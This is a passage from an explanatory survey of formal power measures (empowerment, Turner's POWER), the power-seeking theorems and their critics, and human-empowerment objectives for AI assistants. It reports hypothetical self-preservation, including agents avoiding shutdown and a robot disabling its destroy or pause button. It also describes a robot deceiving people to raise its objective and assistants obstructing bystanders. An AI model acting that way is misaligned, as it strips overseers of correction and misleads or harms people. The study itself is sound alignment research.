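| Left-hand room, where it can stay | 1 bit | 0.58 |
| Right-hand room | 1 bit | 0.67 |

Empowerment is the same in both rooms at every horizon, since the agent can always end up at either of two places. POWER is higher in the right-hand room because the agent can also stay at the place it prefers.

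POWER grows more slowly than empowerment once an agent has many options. For a patient agent that can settle in any of N states, POWER is the average highest reward, N/(N + 1). A robot that can stand in 100 places beside a vase it can break has 200 states to settle in before it breaks the vase and 100 afterwards. Breaking the vase reduces its empowerment by one bit, but reduces its POWER only from 0.995 to 0.990.

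With independent random rewards, POWER is no better than empowerment at measuring the size of an effect. The lamp and the button for a million houses each give the agent two states to choose between, so both have a POWER of 2/3. To make the button count for more, the designer would have to use a distribution of goals in which electricity for many people matters. Notes on the agent's actions also distort POWER. A critic of the paper pointed out in an online forum that if a world's state includes a log of all past actions, the world branches like a tree and every state can have the same POWER.

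### Turner's objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues object that the horizon n is arbitrary and does not reflect how much the agent values later rewards. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. The same happens with a robot that starts in a hallway between two rooms, must move at every step, and has to return to the hallway after each visit to a room. Its empowerment is one bit when n is odd, because it could end up in either room, and zero when n is even, because it always ends up in the hallway. The POWER of the hallway, by contrast, approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

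This oscillation disappears if the robot can stand still, but its designer still has to choose the horizon n. POWER replaces n with a discount factor γ, which is an improvement if the agent already has one. A robot without a task doesn't, so its designer would have to choose γ just as arbitrarily. POWER also requires a distribution of reward functions, and the choice of distribution can reverse how states rank. Turner et al. note that if the only state with a reward is the one in which the agent is off, that state has the highest POWER.

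Another objection is that empowerment ignores what happens before the horizon. In one house, a robot goes first to the kitchen or the study, and then upstairs. The kitchen stairs lead to one bedroom and the study stairs to another. In a second house, both staircases lead to both bedrooms. Empowerment is one bit in both houses, whether the horizon is one step or two, because the robot always has two possible final locations. But in the second house it can choose the downstairs room and the bedroom independently. If each room has a random reward between 0 and 1, the robot can collect 1.33 on average over the two steps, compared with 1.23 in the first house.

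Turner and his co-authors concede that a different channel could solve this problem, one whose output is the whole path through the states instead of the final state. The first house has two possible paths and the second has four, so the robot's empowerment would be one bit in the first and two bits in the second. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because its definition uses optimal value directly. Turner (2022), in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment. The examples support that modest claim by showing that the usual form of empowerment misses some kinds of control, but they don't show that POWER is the better measure for every purpose.

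### Why most goals favour keeping options open

An agent may keep its options open because they are useful for its goal, even if it does not value them for their own sake. Turner and his co-authors proved that this holds for "most" reward functions, which they define by considering every way of reassigning a function's rewards to the states. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second, whichever function's rewards are reassigned.

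The result compares two actions, a and a′, under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent sees the full state and follows an optimal policy.
- The options after a include a copy of the options after a′. That is, by swapping certain pairs of states, one can turn every pattern of future visits available after a′ into one available after a.
- The agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, now.

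Under these conditions, a is optimal for at least as many reassignments as a′, at any discount factor. By a related theorem, agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time tend to end up in the part of the world with more cycles to settle into. A cycle can be a single state in which the agent stays.

For example, suppose that an agent in the hallway can either switch itself off or settle at one of the two places on the right. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and a patient agent stays on in the other four. With 99 places to settle instead of two, being off would be best in only 1% of the orders. The agent stays on because any particular state, including being off, is unlikely to be the best one, and this doesn't require it to fear being switched off.

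An action that leads to more POWER can be the wrong choice for most goals, so the theorem is not true by definition. Turner et al. describe a world in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so a state that is much better for a few goals can have more POWER even if it is no better for most.

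### Whether most goals spare the vase

Breaking a vase removes options, and an earlier version of the paper concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid it. A critic disputed this in the forum. Swapping the rewards of each whole-vase state and its broken-vase counterpart turns any reward function that favours a whole vase into one that favours a broken vase, so the two kinds are equally common. The remaining functions are indifferent, so most reward functions either favour breaking the vase or give no reason to protect it.

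Turner replied that most agents would not break the vase immediately. An agent with a whole vase has every option it would have with a broken one, since it can still break the vase later, and it has other options too. He accepted that many agents might break it eventually. The critic was not convinced that even this narrower claim held in general, but the paper now refers only to "immediately" breaking the vase.

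A simple case shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a robot has two chances to break a vase, one now and one a step later, after which nothing changes. The robot cares mainly about the final state, and its preference about the step in between matters only if it would reach the same final state either way. All rewards are random and independent:

| The robot's preferences | Share of reward functions | First chance | Second chance |
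|---|---|---|---|
| Whole at the end | 1/2 | Spares it | Spares it |
| Broken at the end, whole in between | 1/4 | Spares it | Breaks it |
| Broken at the end and in between | 1/4 | Breaks it | – |

For three quarters of the reward functions, the agent leaves the vase intact at its first chance to break it, as Turner argued. But the vase still ends up broken in half of all cases, as the critic's symmetry argument implies.

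An agent with a goal keeps its options open to use one of them later, and the one it uses may be destructive, so the theorem does not show that agents in general leave things intact. A robot indifferent to the vase will break it even at the first chance if the vase is in its way. For an agent that maximises empowerment, keeping options open is itself the goal, so under the conditions in the previous section it leaves the vase intact at both chances to break it.

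The same critic argued that the conditions of the theorems rarely hold when chance is involved. In Pac-Man, a dead player remains in one final state. If a ghost moves at random, a living player can never keep the whole game in one state, because the ghost's position is part of the state. The living player's options then contain no exact copy of the dead player's single option, so the theorems do not apply, even though staying alive still seems useful. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to satisfy, and a house with people and a cat in it has plenty of such randomness.

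### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems describe optimal policies, but systems trained in complex environments are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of the state. Turner and his co-authors expected their main conclusions to extend to such systems but said they had not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also pointed out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than pick them at random.

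Turner later became more critical of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal presentation of the argument, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Rewards shape a system during training, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal. The optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor predictor of the policy that training produces.

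Turner's thesis contains a more general result that does not assume optimal behaviour. It covers decision-making procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their settings can direct them towards many different outcomes. Turner argues that useful training methods often have this property. He also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. However, this is a share of possible settings, and developers do not choose settings at random.

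According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in three kinds of setting: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and agents in small grid worlds. Researchers do not yet know whether the most advanced trained systems represent being shut down as undesirable.

### Doubts about counting goals

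The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the use of these theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He objects that a tendency to keep options open is much weaker than a tendency to take control from humanity. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

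Thorstad tests the counting argument with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room outside has two, a patient agent's best state is in Dreamland for 98% of the ways of assigning rewards. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead regard those states as much the same, counting states does not predict what it will do and cannot support the argument about shutdown.

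Empowerment gives a definite but not reassuring answer in this case. If the agent's sensor distinguishes the 98 states, empowerment is 6.6 bits in Dreamland and one bit in the room. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore goes to Dreamland and stays there, because it has no other values that would make counting sheep seem pointless. If the sensor gives the same reading in all 98 states, empowerment in Dreamland is zero and the agent avoids going there.

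Thorstad's last objection is that reassigning someone's values tells us little about what that person might easily have been like. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would give him a robber's values, but his upbringing makes it implausible that he could easily have had them. Training might likewise make some goals far more likely than others. Turner and his co-authors had already noted this possibility, but warned that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify. The disagreement is therefore about which goals training is likely to produce, and the theorems don't cover that.

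In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He models an agent as choosing between sets of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one set contains all the lotteries in another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

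His proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, one device lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The other device lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table adds the empowerment that each device provides:

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if only one outcome is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
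| Expected value if only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average best value with uniform random goals | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

An agent that is easy to please benefits more from a device that protects it from the one bad outcome, whereas an agent that is hard to please benefits more from a device that improves its chance of the one good outcome. Empowerment scores the first device twice as high as the second, even for an agent that is hard to please, while POWER, which averages over uniform random goals, scores them equally. Neither measure can therefore replace knowledge of the agent's goals.

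Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theorems would therefore be more informative about an AI system with a realistic chance of gaining such power than about one competing with many others.

Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the others could not prevent it.

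## Giving an agent other people's empowerment as its objective

Researchers who build assistants have used a human empowerment objective, under which an agent tries to increase what a person can do rather than what it can do itself. A household robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to keep the dish from its owner, because the meal would use up an option. If the robot maximises the owner's empowerment instead, it has a reason to put the dish within reach, because holding it back would remove the owner's choice between eating and not eating, which is one bit of empowerment.

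Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed such an objective for robots in general in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The three laws come from Isaac Asimov's fiction and require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani's objective also has three parts: the person's empowerment, the robot's own, and the person's influence over the robot. The companion characters in computer games were rewarded for their influence over the player, which kept them close by. Rewarding the person's influence over the robot gives the robot a reason to respond to what the person does.

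### Assistance without guessing the goal

Most assistants have to work out what a person wants before they can help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoided this step by training an assistant with the reward

R = R(general) + c · E(human)

R(general) covers requirements that do not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight given to the person's empowerment. In the introductory example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal might open door B by mistake. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person does not fit through it, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

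They compared the two approaches in a grid world where a simulated person walked towards a goal and heavy blocks stood in the way. Only the assistant could move the blocks. It estimated the person's empowerment from 1,000 random simulations, by counting the different positions in which the person and the blocks ended up. These are the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid:

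| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The assistants that inferred the person's goal failed when they put a block on the goal location. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took longer, because it also opened paths the person did not need. Acting on a good guess about the goal is therefore more efficient, but empowerment is safer when the guess may be wrong.

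Du and colleagues then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot that could override the player's inputs was rewarded for successful landings but did not know where the site was. Because empowerment takes too long to calculate during play, the researchers based a bonus on a rough substitute, the variance of the lander's final position in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this bonus and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft. Players also rated their control higher with that copilot (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

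The bonus worked only with a small weight. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. A hovering craft can move in more directions than a landed one, so the copilot preserved options that the player wanted to give up by landing. The random simulations probably made this worse, because they measured how far the lander could move from a given position, ignoring that the copilot would not let the player move it.

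### Training language models to leave decisions to people

Random simulation becomes impractical in larger environments, so Vivek Myers and colleagues replaced it with a trained network in *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (2024). The network learns to distinguish the future that actually occurred from other futures. Their assistant uses it to estimate the person's effective empowerment, much as EELMA does, and acts to maximise that estimate.

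Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a person is programming. Such assistants often suggest a long block that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and repair. The researchers wanted an assistant that stops before a decision. They measured the programmer's influence as the mutual information between the next token, a word or part of one, and the later text. This cannot exceed the uncertainty about the next token:

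I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If a language model can predict what the programmer will type, the programmer has little influence at that point, so the assistant can type this part without taking a decision away from them. To create training examples, the method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random place and finds the longest continuation that a language model gives a probability above a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest only that continuation, and no one has to rate its suggestions.

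The researchers trained assistants on attempts at 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others. Another model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training attempts and also played the programmer. On average, the method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% compared with a baseline trained on the same attempts without the threshold.

In a further test, 18 people tried the assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens:

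| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues note that ordinary code may need a better estimate of what is predictable. The bound is also loose. A variable's name can be hard to predict yet make almost no difference to the program, so the assistant will sometimes stop at choices that do not matter. The assistant also empowers people only in a narrow sense, by saving them typing and leaving the consequential choices to them. It does not give the programmer new options, as the robot does by moving a block.

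### Harm to bystanders

All these assistants served one person and had nobody else to consider. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander, whom the assistant affects but does not serve. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms, unintentionally making it harder for the manager's colleagues to arrange their own work.

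To measure such harm, the researchers add up a person's effective empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less. J(B, π) is the bystander's total when the assistant follows policy π. The bystander is disempowered if this total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant:

D = J(B, reference) − J(B, π) > 0

The same comparison works for a single action a in a state s. Let Q(U, s, a) and Q(B, s, a) be the totals that the user and the bystander can expect if the assistant takes action a and then continues with its own policy. Q₀(U, s) and Q₀(B, s) are their totals if the reference assistant acts from s onwards. Then

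user gain = Q(U, s, a) − Q₀(U, s)

bystander loss = Q₀(B, s) − Q(B, s, a)

An action for which both are positive helps the user at the bystander's expense. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses such actions so much more often than the reference assistant does that the losses outweigh any benefits the bystander gets from its other behaviour. This is close to simple accounting, but it implies that the harm depends on the assistant's choices as well as the room's layout.

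They tested this in 400 randomly generated grid worlds of five by five cells, with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps, and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The reference assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of worlds in which the bystander lost empowerment:

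| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the more capable assistants, in the last two rows. The researchers think that an assistant focused on the user's goal freezes the bystander to stop them from getting in the way. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, because its estimate of the user's options assumed that the bystander would move at random. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user and may find one that leaves the bystander alone.

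In the worlds with the greatest losses, one assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. A third, which could move any box, left the bystander shut in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. A fourth froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

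The bystander in the corner counts as disempowered only because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box and let them out. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this assistant caused no loss. The other three assistants obstructed the bystander themselves. The percentages therefore combine harm with failure to help. They also measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, but not how much they lost.

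### How this differs from a broken vase

The side-effect penalties from earlier sections measure what the agent itself can still do, so they can easily miss another person's loss of options. For example, a person shut in by a box loses options that a neighbour on the other side may never notice are gone. Unlike a broken vase, which stays broken for everyone after the robot has left, this harm ends as soon as someone moves the box.

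According to Yang and colleagues, a bystander can lose influence even while every state of the world still occurs. Suppose the household robot opens and closes a lodger's door at times it chooses. The lodger still gets in and out, so every place remains reachable. But the lodger's actions no longer affect whether the door is open, so the door adds nothing to their empowerment.

The researchers tested one remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 worlds where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 worlds and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The researchers point out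 that weighting the two people equally is only one possible choice, and that an assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Summing people's empowerment gives each bit equal weight, whoever has it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that gives more weight to people with few options and replaces empowerment with a measure of which goals a person could attain. They revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) and derived most of its form from axioms.

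A goal g is any set of states that a person might want to bring about. The robot does not try to find out which goal someone has. It needs a model of how the person would act if they had that goal, including their mistakes. The person's capability C(s, g) is 1 if state s already fulfils the goal. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the world ends without fulfilling the goal, C is zero. C is therefore the probability that the person will attain the goal, reduced for delay. The person's individual power is

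I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment in a deterministic world. The two measures differ when chance is involved. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. Their empowerment is one bit, because the choice of coin determines which pair of outcomes is possible. Their power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, because they cannot count on any of the four outcomes. Turner's POWER also concerns goals, but it assumes the agent pursues them perfectly.

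The power of everyone together is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose a heavy box has to stand somewhere in the house where the robot's owner and a lodger live. Each can reach four places in their own room, or 16 if they can also get out. A box in the hallway would leave each of them with seven. If every place is a goal that they can attain for certain, the powers in bits, with ξ = 1, are:

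| Position of the box | Owner | Lodger | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's door | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.68 |
| Lodger's door | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.68 |
| Hallway | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.61 | 1.81 |

A robot that serves only the owner puts the box in front of the lodger's door. A robot that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment puts it in front of either door. Only the robot that maximises P puts it in the hallway, although the two people then have fewer bits of empowerment in total.

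With ξ = 1, the robot cannot justify taking away a person's last choice between two options by giving more power to one other person who has a single such choice, no matter how much more. Giving enough power to two such people could justify it. With ξ = 2, even three would not be enough. The complete objective also adds up power over time and guards against periods in which people have very little. The robot favours high-scoring actions rather than always taking the highest-scoring one, because the measure is likely to miss some aspects of power.

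### Menus, confirmations and off-buttons

Heitzig and Potham worked out what a robot with this objective would do in several simple situations. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If there are k options, the person picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliable they are. Their power is highest at about

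k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, so the robot would offer six options. Ignoring delay, the values are:

| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer them as many options as it could, but by the other measure, a menu of 100 options is worse than no choice.

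A person's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If a confirmation contradicts the order, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Without a confirmation, the person's capability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. With one confirmation it rises to 0.964, because the robot does the wrong thing only if the person makes two mistakes in a row. With two confirmations it falls to 0.958, because the extra delay lowers capability more than preventing further mistakes raises it. The best number of rounds is therefore two, the order and one confirmation. In the 2025 version of the model, the best number was three, because that version did not discount the time taken by the final, successful attempt.

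This calculation assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If the objective also counts future power and the order is irreversible, the robot has a further reason to delay, because the person can still choose until the robot acts. The robot does eventually obey, because if the person's orders had no effect, the person would never have had the choice. The hovering copilot lacked this reason to obey.

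The most consequential prediction of the 2026 model is that the robot will usually keep its pause button working but disable its destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. A working button gives people an additional choice, but if they use it, they lose the robot's help. In one example, a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds 1. The robot leaves the pause button on if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. Above that rate, the expected loss of help outweighs the value of the button.

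The more useful the robot believes it is, the more reason it therefore has to resist a pause. If people come to depend on it, they lose more power when it is paused, which gives it more reason to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or turn against people at some point, so that it has a reason to prevent such dependence. That assumption does not follow from the objective and would have to be added.

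### The gridworld test and known drawbacks

The only experiment so far comes from the 2025 paper. A robot and a simulated person were in a small grid world, with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot did not know the real goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce a helpful sequence of actions without any reward for the individual steps. With only one person present, the experiment could not test the extra weight the objective gives to people with little power, which is its biggest difference from earlier objectives.

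Heitzig and Potham themselves describe several undesirable behaviours. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the ones they can read and goes on to the next box, because passing on the others would take time and not help anyone. People gain power with each box, but the robot gains more.

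In another example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. Each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The robot can therefore raise P by falsely convincing each person that the other will defect, which leads both to cooperate. The paper proposes an additional penalty for false beliefs, since the objective contains no reason to be honest when deception gives people more power.

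The result also depends on the robot's model of the world and of human behaviour. If training makes the model too optimistic about what people can attain, the robot will calculate that it has empowered them when it has not. The choice of goals matters too, because a goal that the designer describes in many slightly different versions counts many times. Thorstad's Dreamland exposed the same weakness in counting arguments about power-seeking.

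### When people want fewer options

All these objectives face the objection that more options are not always better for people. The results on menus resolve only part of this objection. People who make mistakes can be worse off with a longer menu, and a measure that includes those mistakes can account for the loss.

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. For a person with about 100 attainable goals and a robot with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below roughly one in a million at each step. Most people would approve of this result, but the same reasoning gives the robot a reason to withhold anything that might greatly reduce a person's later options, even if the person has good reasons to want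 it. Joining a monastery or having a child, for example, also means giving up many possible futures.

People sometimes also limit themselves deliberately. An owner who is trying to stop smoking might ask the robot to throw away the cigarettes. A robot that maximises the owner's empowerment has a reason to refuse, because the owner can do less without them. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a house without cigarettes is a possible goal, so always refusing such requests would reduce the owner's power. A robot that maximises this measure would probably ask for confirmation and then comply, but nothing in the measure implies that the owner is better off afterwards.

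The underlying difficulty is that these objectives count what people could do, regardless of what matters to them. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot give more weight to goals a person seems likely to have, and revise those weights as it learns. The more the robot relies on these weights, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant, and the more it can go wrong by misjudging the person's goal, as the assistants in Du's grid world did.

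### Whose options count

If an agent protects a person's options instead of its own, much of the conflict with avoiding disruption for that person goes away. The robot no longer has a reason to keep food from its owner, and it still has a reason to protect a vase that the owner could use. But it helps by clearing boxes and unlocking doors, which rearranges the house, so it does not meet the stricter standard of changing as little as possible.

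The conflict remains for everyone else. If the lodger is about to eat the last portion of food, a robot that serves only the owner has a reason to take it so that the owner can choose to eat it. This is the same interference as before, but now on the owner's behalf. The robot also has no reason to protect a vase in the lodger's room if the owner never goes there.

If the robot has to consider everyone, its designer must decide how much each person's options count. The results for joint empowerment show that this decision can leave the user much worse off, and someone who buys an assistant may not want one that disadvantages them to help strangers. The axioms behind P favour those with the least power, but they rest on a view about fairness that a designer could reject. Heitzig and Potham add that in very large settings someone must also decide who counts as a person and how to treat people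 who do not yet exist.

A more modest option is to have the assistant serve its user and to use their measure only to restrict what it may do to others. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose allowing an action only if people's long-term power is expected to be at least as high as if it stayed at its present level. This rule resembles the penalties on side effects, but is based on human power instead of the states the agent can reach. But like a starting-state baseline, it would lead the assistant to interfere, in this case by preventing people from losing power through their own decisions.
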